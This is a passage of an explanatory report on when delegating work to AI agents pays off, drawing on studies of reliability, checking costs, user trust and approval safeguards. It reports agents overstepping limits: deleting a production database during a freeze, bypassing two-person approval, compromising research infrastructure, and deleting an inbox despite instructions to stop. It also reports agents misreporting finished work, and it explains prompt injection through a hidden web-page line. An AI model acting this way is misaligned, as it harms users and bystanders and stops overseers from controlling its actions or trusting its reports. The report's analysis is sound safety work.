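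Human help also affects what counts as success. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. An agent that needs a brief correction halfway through can still save its user hours, but the user has to be available to correct it.

OpenAI's October figures also provide a rough check on Ord's original rule. If doubling a task's length squared the success rate, 46% on the shorter tasks would fall to 21% on the longer ones, but OpenAI reported 35%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this smaller drop, and so would researchers delegating long tasks only when they suit an agent.

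At higher success rates, the tasks become very short. An estimate extrapolated from METR's results gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the figure from Google's. These ratios imply that agents reached 80% success on real work only when the task would take a person no more than about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

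The 26.7-hour figure is converted from scores on a different index, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. But a large gap is plausible, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Rare but severe failures

A success rate counts a hotel booked for the wrong night and a deleted database as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because good behaviour on 99 tasks would hide a catastrophe on the hundredth.

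Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases, some involving simple chatbots. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and he learned of it only afterwards. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, affecting customers who had never dealt with the agent.

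Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found each kind both where people took part in every step and where the agent worked largely alone. The failures took different forms when agents had more autonomy, and those cases included irreversible actions, harm to outsiders, and lapses in supervision while everything still seemed to be going well. The collection can't show how common such failures are, because the databases record publicly reported incidents and leave out tasks that went smoothly.

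AI developers and testers have had serious incidents too. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a model under test had acted against a real software project outside the institute.

Agents can also fail because someone deliberately misleads them. An agent receives web pages and emails as text, just like its user's instructions, and it may mistake one for the other. For example, a hotel's page could contain a hidden line telling any visiting agent to send the guest's passport number to a certain address. Researchers call this prompt injection. Calculations that treat failures as random don't apply to it, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it on every copy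 of the model. Rabanser and colleagues did not test for such attacks, so an agent could do well on all twelve of their measures and still be easy to hijack.

Ordinary tests are too small to rule out rare disasters. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 tasks. If it's tested five times on each of 26 airline tasks, there's an 88% chance that no disaster occurs in those 130 attempts. But a user who delegates ten tasks a day would suffer one about every hundred days, and if a provider had a million such users, its agents would cause about 10,000 disasters a day.

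### Does reliability come with capability?

On an optimistic view, agents will become reliable enough as models improve. If a better model halves the chance of failure at every moment of a task, all its horizons double, including the one for 99% success. In METR's original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, and METR expects horizons for higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Ord calculated from his original rule that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. Newer models are also safer in some respects. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest ones broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, though they still sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount.

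But the 80% horizon may no longer be growing as fast as the 50% horizon. It was about a quarter as long for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less than a fifth as long for GPT-5, and about a fourteenth as long for Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's February estimate. Measurement error could account for much of the last drop, since the ratio would be about a fifth at the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval. Even so, these figures don't show dependable performance catching up.

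The slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found is also evidence against the optimistic view, but it is limited evidence. They designed their scores to separate reliability from accuracy, so the scores may not reflect large improvements for users. An agent whose success rate rises from 60% to 90% fails only a quarter as often, even if its remaining failures are just as hard to predict. They also covered only two benchmarks and none of the models released in the autumn of 2026. Their point about autonomy still holds. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a good assistant to someone who reviews its work, but that person can't leave it to work unsupervised.

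People also respond to better agents by giving them harder work. OpenAI reports that its researchers have been delegating longer and more complex tasks as the agents improve. If users keep giving an agent tasks at the edge of its ability, they may see it fail about as often as before, even though it has become more reliable on their earlier tasks. To benefit from that reliability, they would have to keep to tasks well below its 50% horizon. By Ord's original rule, that means tasks about a third of that length for 80% success and a seventieth for 99%.

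## When does delegating save effort once checking is counted?

An agent that sometimes fails can still be worth using, but the user has to instruct it, check its work and deal with its failures. For some tasks, checking takes about as much time and skill as doing the work would.

### The cost of one task

With everything measured in minutes of her time, she should delegate when

I + V + q·s·R + q·(1 − s)·L + F < H.

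H is the time the task would take her, I is the time she spends on instructions, and V is the time she spends checking. The agent fails with probability q, and she catches a share s of the failures. Each failure she catches takes R minutes to repair, and each one she misses causes a loss of L later. F is the agent's fee, converted into minutes.

Suppose a task would take a user 60 minutes by hand. If she delegates it, she spends 5 minutes instructing the agent and 10 checking its work. The agent succeeds 80% of the time, and her check catches nine failures in ten. When she catches a failure, she redoes the whole task by hand. A failure she misses takes 20 hours to put right. In 100 such tasks, she catches 18 failures and misses two, which adds an average of 10.8 minutes of redoing and 24 minutes of repairs to each task. The total is about 50 minutes per task, so delegating saves about 10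 minutes, before counting the agent's fee. It seems to save 34 because she sees only 26 minutes of work, while the repairs come later and may fall to someone else.

This assumes that her own work is flawless. If she too made a 20-hour mistake in one task out of 100, doing everything by hand would take an average of 72 minutes per task, and delegating would save her about 20 minutes per task.

The next table shows the total minutes for other checking times and stakes, with everything else unchanged. If the total is above 60, she is better off doing the task herself.

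| Cost of a missed failure | 2-minute check | 10-minute check | 30-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 19 | 27 | 47 |
| 20 hours | 42 | 50 | 70 |
| 40 hours | 66 | 74 | 94 |

Agents suit tasks whose results are quick to check and whose mistakes do little harm. Booking a refundable flight is one of these, because the user can check the time and price at a glance and cancel if the agent got them wrong. Summarizing a long contract is less suitable, because the user has to read the contract to check the summary properly, and a missed clause could be very expensive.

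The agent also has to be more reliable when a missed failure would waste more time. If checking takes 10 minutes and a missed failure would waste 20 hours, delegating saves time only if the agent's success rate is at least 74%. If a missed failure would waste one hour, 25% is enough. When the loss would be less than about two hours, she does best not to check.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long an error must take to catch and fix before a tool stops saving time. He applies this to an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some guidance on using it finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without it, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of the consultants without GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore saved time on this problem only if catching and correcting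 a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

An employee may not bear the whole loss from a missed failure. If it loses her firm 20 hours but takes only an hour of her own time, she saves the most time by skipping the check, and the firm loses about four hours per task on average. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict formally in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker's best choice can switch abruptly between doing the task herself, delegating it and checking, and delegating it without checking, so two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to check may behave very differently. A better AI makes some workers' work less valuable to the firm, because it makes delegating without checking more attractive to them.

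### How long to check

The 10-minute check in the example is too short. Lijo borrows a rule from the mathematics of search, in which V minutes of checking find an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The user should keep checking until another minute would save her less than a minute of expected loss. That happens once the chance that an unnoticed error remains has fallen to

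κ / (L − R).

If 10 minutes of checking catches 90% of failures, κ is 4.3 minutes and this threshold is 0.38%. She reaches it after 17 minutes of checking. The longer check cuts the total time for the task from 50 minutes to less than 39.

The threshold doesn't depend on how good the agent is. If its failure rate fell from 20% to 2%, she could shorten her check from 17 minutes to 7, but she would still let errors through in 0.38% of tasks. A better agent saves her time without making her results more accurate, until it fails so rarely that she can stop checking. To be 95% confident that it had reached that point, she would need to see nearly 800 consecutive results of the same kind without a failure. Anything that makes errors easier to find, such as links to sources or automatic tests, lowers the threshold and so improves accuracy too. Her skill also affects κ, so checking could become slower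 if she falls out of practice.

All this assumes that errors turn up at a steady rate. Lijo found that with other search patterns, the threshold shifts as the agent improves. But a user who thinks the agent is better than it is will still check less and miss more errors.

Checking time also limits how much delegation can speed up work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on tasks from professionals' real work, estimates how much time experts save by reviewing a model's draft and redoing the task if the draft isn't good enough. Lijo reports that on one set of tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review it, while GPT-5 produced a draft in under five. Experts who tried one draft would work 1.12 times as fast as without the model, and those who kept trying new drafts would work 1.39 times as fast. Repeated attempts help less if the agent keeps failing on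 the same tasks, as agents often do.

GPT-5 is now an old model, and drafts from newer ones need fewer corrections. But even if every draft were perfect, the 109 minutes of review would limit the gain to a factor of about 3.6. That limit won't rise unless people review faster or check only some of the drafts.

People can also lose time overall. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Lijo reanalysed the 246 tasks and found the data consistent with AI speeding up anywhere from 3% to 82% of them. In a follow-up in late 2025, returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, but there were only nine of them, and METR warned that the sample was selective.

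### How many agents can one person direct?

A user can run several agents at once, but she still has to instruct each one and check its work. If that takes her 15 minutes for each hour-long task, she can delegate at most 32 tasks in an eight-hour day, even if the agents never fail. That is four times what she could do by hand. If the agents fail one time in five and she redoes the failures she catches, she gets through 18 or 19.

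Roboticists studied this limit long before there were AI agents. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined "fan-out" as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it. If an agent has a neglect time of 30 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention, one person can direct (30 + 6) / 6 = 6 agents.

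She can manage at most six agents if they stop neatly one after another. If both times vary at random around these averages, a standard queueing calculation shows that about four of the six are working at any moment, while one waits for her.

Interaction time also rises with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and telling it. They think regaining an understanding of the robot's situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. Suppose each additional agent adds half a minute to every interaction, because the user has more to remember. Fan-out then falls from 6 to just under 5. If the agents could work alone for an hour instead of half an hour, fan-out would rise to 7.5, whereas the simple formula gives 11.

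Some people already direct about this many agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that 28.6% of users within OpenAI had at some point run at least five agents at once, while 10.7% had never run more than one at a time. OpenAI's staff are unusually expert, and most users outside the company still did most of their work themselves. People may also have run more agents than they could supervise well.

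Better software can reduce the attention each agent needs. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a tool that helps programmers plan parallel work, keep records of it and see which agent needs their attention. In a controlled study with 16 participants, people who used it completed more tasks, ran more agents at once and spent less effort tracking them. But some felt they knew the code less well, and they didn't always know how to redirect an agent that needed help. So a tool that saves attention may also make it harder to step in when something goes wrong.

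### When does a team beat a single agent?

The user could instead have one agent supervise the others. She would then write one set of instructions and check one result. Whether the result is better depends on the task.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. The agents in a team worked separately, reported to an orchestrator (an agent that assigns the work and combines the results), debated as equals, or both reported to an orchestrator and debated with each other. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, and gave each team about the same total computing budget as the single agent.

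Teams did best on financial analysis, where using a team with an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while the four kinds of team succeeded between 17.0% and 34.6% of the time. One team assigned an agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, which left only the third with useful work. Averaged over all the benchmarks, teams performed almost the same as a single agent, but those with an orchestrator took nearly four times as many turns.

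Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. There were exceptions, such as common office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and a debating team 66.4%. But if the rule roughly holds, adding agents would do little to improve on one that already succeeds on 80% of tasks.

These results may understate how well today's teams of agents perform. The strongest models in the study date from 2025, and the average budget was 4,800 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, which is very little for a long task. People often use a team because they want to apply more computing power to a problem than one agent can use well.

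Extra computing power, though, can improve results without any teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found that many of them compared a team with a single attempt by one model. The team did better in 123 of these comparisons, but it lost its lead in 53 of those when the single model could also make several attempts. In one study, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time, so debating made the agents less accurate.

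Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, suggest that teams of agents may do worse than a single agent because information can be lost when they pass messages, whereas a single agent has all the information. In their tests, single agents with the same reasoning budget matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts. Their theory also predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent uses the information it is given badly, which may happen when there is too much.

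Orchestrators run into the same problems as human supervisors. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes coding projects in which the main agent started too many helpers or failed to monitor them, so the deadline passed before they returned their results. In other projects, many helpers worked at once, but the steps that determined the finish time still had to be done one after another. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares such teams to networks of computers, which also lose time to communication, conflicting versions and waiting for the slowest member.

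### What users say about supervising agents

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how users feel about this. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from the end of January to late April 2026, about OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Kurian uses. A language model picked out the first-person accounts, and GPT-5 mini labelled each one with the value at stake for the writer (such as autonomy, privacy or affordability), the part of the agent involved, whether the experience met the value, and any outcome the writer reported. This left 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 reported an outcome.

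OpenClaw met users' values in 67.7% of posts about how well it did a task and 76.1% of posts about time, but in only 29.4% of posts about the work of supervising it. The rate for supervision was below 50% in all six groups of values that the researchers distinguished. OpenClaw met users' values in 34.7% of posts about what a run cost and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. Of the agent's 18 parts, resource accounting, which covers what a run consumes and what the user pays for it, had the lowest rate, at 35.3%. One user discovered that he was paying for an expensive model to check 48 times a day whether anything was scheduled.

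The posts also suggest which kinds of supervision people mind. Users were content to set a rule in advance, such as "nothing sends without a human", or to review the results afterwards. They complained when the agent interrupted a run to ask about something they had already approved, or sent its request to a screen nobody was watching. These interruptions shorten neglect time, so they also reduce the number of agents a person can direct. Ma and colleagues recommend approvals that stay in force for similar steps, and a spending limit the agent can't exceed instead of an alert the user has to watch for.

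The percentages don't measure how often OpenClaw satisfies its users. The study is better evidence of what bothers users than of how many are bothered, because the writers were early adopters who chose to post, and one person may have written many of the posts. Six people checked 400 posts, and the model's labels matched theirs well for common categories but less well for some of the others. People also have little reason to mention supervision unless it annoys them, so a post about the "workload" of supervising is likely to be a complaint. That probably accounts for part of the gap between supervision and results.

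### Doing more things, and doing them worse

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects workers with agents to do a mediocre job on many tasks instead of a thorough job on a few. In an interview with AI Frontiers, he compared agents to email: "The more emails I write, the more emails I get back." Communication improved enormously in the 1980s and 1990s, he said, but productivity statistics show only a blip. Offices seemed to use the new capacity for more back-office work, and people gained no extra time to think.

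The 60-minute task shows how this could happen. With 10-minute checks, the user gets through 18 or 19 tasks a day and misses a failure about once every three days. If she halves her checks to fit in more work, she gets through 26 tasks, but by Lijo's search rule she misses more than one and a half failures a day. At 20 hours each, those failures lose far more time than the extra tasks save. Her output looks better in the meantime because a firm can count tasks immediately but learns of the failures later, if at all.

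Frey's objection is weaker for small, reversible tasks, where doing more and checking less can be the right choice. It also depends on people doing the checking, but agents might check one another instead. If an AI reviewer caught as many failures as the user's 10-minute check and took none of her time, the total for the 60-minute task would fall from 50 minutes to 40.

Some evidence suggests that agents can do this. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams of agents that checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents. If the failure rate in the example fell by the same proportion, the user would save about eight minutes a task, but she would still need to check.

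An AI reviewer can also be misled about how much checking is necessary. Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5 draft short briefs with nine figures from company accounts, planted a wrong figure in 30% of them, and gave them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 to review. The reviewer could look up the original accounts, but its instructions set a penalty for each lookup and for each error it missed. It let no wrong figures through when Lijo told it the true error rate. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding a warning that the stated rate was unverified barely helped.

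In this experiment, the reviewer missed wrong figures because it didn't look up the lines that exposed them. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure. But Lijo had planted the errors, and Haiku made none of its own in 140 briefs, so the experiment can't show whether a reviewer would overlook the mistakes that a similar model makes naturally.

A second check is much less useful if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose an AI reviewer and the user each catch nine failures in ten, and the agent fails on 200 tasks out of 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, only two failures get past both. If they miss the same failures, 20 get past both, and the second check adds nothing. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor reviewer, and a different model may be a better one. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web research benchmark. Mixed teams with an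 orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher. These scores measure overall success, so they don't show how often different models miss the same error.

The user can at least decide how thoroughly the reviewer works. When Lijo fixed the number of lookups at three, the reviewer caught 48% of the planted errors. When he fixed it at nine, enough to check every figure, it caught them all. But such thoroughness isn't always worth the extra money and time. In a separate comparison, Haiku with a Sonnet reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and neither arrangement let any errors through.

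## Do users trust agents to the right degree?

How much a user should check an agent's work depends on how often it fails, but she can only act on how often she thinks it fails. Her trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with the agent's reliability on the task at hand. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See (2004) separated trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. They also asked how finely people adjust their trust to what a machine does well and what it does badly. Suppose a traveller expects her agent to book 75% of trips correctly, but it correctly books 95% of domestic flights and 55% of international ones. Her estimate may be right on average, but she will check the domestic bookings too much and the international ones too little.

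Checking an agent a little too much wastes less time than checking it too little or refusing to delegate. In the earlier example of a 60-minute task, the best check took 17 minutes if the agent failed one time in five, and 7 minutes if it failed one time in fifty. If the user gives the worse agent the shorter check, the task takes almost 70 minutes on average instead of 39, so she would be faster without the agent. If she gives the better agent the longer check, the task takes 24 minutes on average instead of 18. But if she distrusts the better agent so much that she does the task by hand, it takes 60 minutes instead of 18.

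### Why agents are hard to judge

Agents succeed far more often at some tasks than at others that look similar, so a user who has seen an agent make ten good restaurant bookings has learned little about how it will handle a tax form. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people still carry their expectations of a multi-purpose AI from one task to the next and revise them slowly.

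Users often get feedback on an agent's work late. A clause missing from a contract summary, for example, may not matter for years. Until then, the agent's own report is often the only evidence, and it can be wrong. In one Reddit post that Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected for *Babysitting AI Agents*, an agent reported that it had finished changing 15 files when it had left one undone.

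Even professionals see only part of what an agent does. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. The practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could inspect, such as outputs, file changes and logs, and were less sure how the agents made decisions or used data.

The agent may also change before the user has learned much about it. At ten tasks a week, she would need a year and a half to see the nearly 800 flawless results required before she could safely stop checking. The provider would probably replace the model several times during that period.

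### What people want to hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it were able to do the whole task. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). People were most willing to delegate travel (2.40 on average) and communication (2.37), and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51). They wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%.

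Trust predicted people's preferences about delegation better than anything else in the survey. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with almost half a point more delegation. Concern about privacy did not separately predict delegation, although it was high for finance and mental health. On average, people trusted an AI agent (3.02 out of 5) less than a human worker (3.41) or a person and an AI working together (3.43).

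Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people want the AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". But only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or some other control. Other participants may have taken such control for granted, since they were asked only how they would like the AI to do the task.

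People are also more cautious about an AI that would act for them than one that would only advise them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people saw three AI advisors, each designed to match their values in its decisions, its reasons or both. Participants rejected all three in 12% of cases when choosing an advisor to consult on a new task, and in 38% when choosing one to act on their behalf.

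Both studies asked about imaginary tasks, but Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five tasks: finding a payment deadline in a folder, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule, and checking which version of an assignment to submit. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated their trust at an average of 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at an average of 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for the rest. All 20 objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without letting them review it. They were much calmer about the assignment, where the stakes were higher but the agent only gave advice.

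The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked first. One student had told OpenClaw to send an email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review.

But the students also rated the email as the least successful of the five results, so its quality may explain part of their distrust. Because OpenClaw did well on the other tasks, the study can't show whether people mind an unauthorised action more than a badly wrong answer. Only the email task reached another person, so it's unclear whether the students cared more that the email was irreversible or that a professor would read it.

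### The failures people notice

Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases where an agent had handled a delegated task in a way its user didn't expect. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 kinds. The most common were continuing to run without making progress (15%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13%), departing from the expected plan (12%) and misreporting what the agent had done (10%). Most of the posts came from technically minded users. They include only failures that users noticed, and they show what people complain about more than what goes wrong most often.

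The researchers then gave 73 experienced users short descriptions of five kinds of failure each, and asked whether they had experienced each kind, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). The kinds rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a drastic step without asking, and claiming to have done work that the agent hadn't done. Only 5 of the 17 users asked about bypassed controls said they had experienced one, but others may have had one without knowing.

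Users also fail to recall some of the evidence. Before showing the descriptions, the researchers asked for an example of an agent letting the user down, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of delegation. None of the 36 mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it had experienced it.

People who had been through a failure considered it less serious than people who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to delegate again. This differs from algorithm aversion, where people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still does better than a person. The experienced users may have learned how to repair the damage or become used to failures. Or the people with the worst experiences may have given up on agents and so never joined the study.

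### What changes with experience

Usage records show how people's supervision of agents changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

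Anthropic thinks that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching for the moments when they are needed. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, which supports this view. Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, also supports it. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Those with expert knowledge of the task set off 12 actions with each instruction, compared with five for novices, and reached a verified success about twice as often. Experts seem able to delegate more without losing control of the result.

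But a language model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went smoothly. Knowing the subject is also different from having long experience with the agent.

Complacency could produce the same pattern of approvals and interruptions. A user who is asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one. Once she turns approvals off, she can stop a bad action only by interrupting, so she may interrupt more often even if she catches fewer mistakes overall.

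The rate per turn can also mislead, because some turns contain more actions. Suppose new users' turns contain five actions and experienced users' turns contain 12, as novices' and experts' turns did in the later study. New users would then interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. This comparison is only an illustration, because it mixes experience with expertise, but it shows that a higher rate per turn doesn't prove closer supervision.

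Researchers can't tell good judgement from complacency without knowing what share of the agent's mistakes each group catches. Anthropic's usage data don't include this, but they suggest where users direct their attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them is not careless in itself. Still, Salerno and colleagues warn software designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may reflect fatigue. Experienced users may judge plans well and still miss a dangerous step when the agent carries them out.

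### Do people trust agents too little?

Under-use is harder to demonstrate. Anthropic argued in February that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. It noted that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledged that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since METR's is based on how long tasks take humans. Also, few users would want to leave an agent alone with a task it fails half the time.

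Some people want an agent's help but refuse to delegate. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (October 2026), the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love an assistant to order things and pay his bills. But he won't give any commercial agent access to his email, bank details or health records, because someone could exploit it or it could exceed its instructions. His refusal counts as disuse only if the benefit to him would outweigh the risk. An agent that reads his email could do serious damage in a single failure, so his caution may be well calibrated even if the agent is usually reliable.

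### How well approval prompts work

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

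Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands (89.0%) and let through 116. The testers had refused only six of those 116, so having them check every action that auto mode approved would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without interruption. But independent evidence suggests that approval is a weak safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not what it would do to the files.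 For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

Users were already approving requests they didn't understand before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 which found that few people read or understood the permission screens of phone apps, and that they accepted familiar-looking consent boxes out of habit. An agent's request may not give even a careful reader the information she needs to judge it, because an action that is harmless alone can be harmful in combination with earlier ones. Attackers could also wear users down with requests or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

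In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individuals and small teams, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands. Users of auto mode see fewer approval requests, but they have to decide how far to trust the reviewer as well as the agent.

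### Limits, previews and undo

A user can also set limits in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some approved or refused each action individually, and others relied on an automated reviewer. The rest wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

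The people who wrote rules got the least protection. Judging from Yan's figures, they blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for people who judged every action and 54% for the automated reviewer. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The experiment is therefore better evidence about "ask" rules than about firm limits, which few participants set.

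Yan's participants who judged every action did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they had an easier task. More than a third of the actions they saw were out of bounds, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Everyday use is probably more like Anthropic's test, because most of what an agent does is harmless.

Limits work best when software enforces them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. It could not have done this if her email account had not allowed it to delete messages. Users can also confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this takes work, because users must configure each new ability the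 agent needs. Broad exceptions can undo these limits. By June, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

Of the 20 students who used OpenClaw, 15 asked for better previews. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) suggests that previews may not be enough. In its experiment, 360 participants in an invented investment scenario told an AI assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead. These participants could see the full text on the screen and ask for changes, but 45 of the 60 sent the letter.

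Some of the 45 may have agreed with the new version. When asked, 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment, as did 43% of the participants whose assistant had written the correct letter. The other 11 still wanted to cancel, so the letter they sent contradicted their stated intention. Yang asked only after they had sent it, so it's unclear whether they had noticed the change. He recommends that the assistant flag any important departure from the instructions separately and ask the user to approve it.

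Such questions can also stop people from finishing. When the assistant asked participants whether they wanted its opinion before it wrote the letter, 61% sent a letter, compared with 88% when it just wrote what they had asked for.

An agent could ask for permission much less often if it did so only before actions the user can't undo. Salerno and colleagues recommend making reversibility clearer in permission requests. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of actions through its public API appeared irreversible, by Claude's own classification. At that rate, an agent would ask about once in every 125 actions, and the user might read the request. She could reverse the other actions if she noticed the problem in time. After an agent made changes he hadn't asked for, one programmer in Mittal and colleagues' study compared the files with the earlier version, discarded everything and redid the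 work himself. He rated the failure as only slightly serious.

None of these experiments tested undo on its own, and undo doesn't help with mistakes that users don't notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether users catch them. Anthropic did something similar with its dangerous commands, but only to measure how well its testers caught them. Regular tests of this kind would let a user find out, before a real mistake did any harm, that she was checking too little.

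## Do people lose the skills they delegate?

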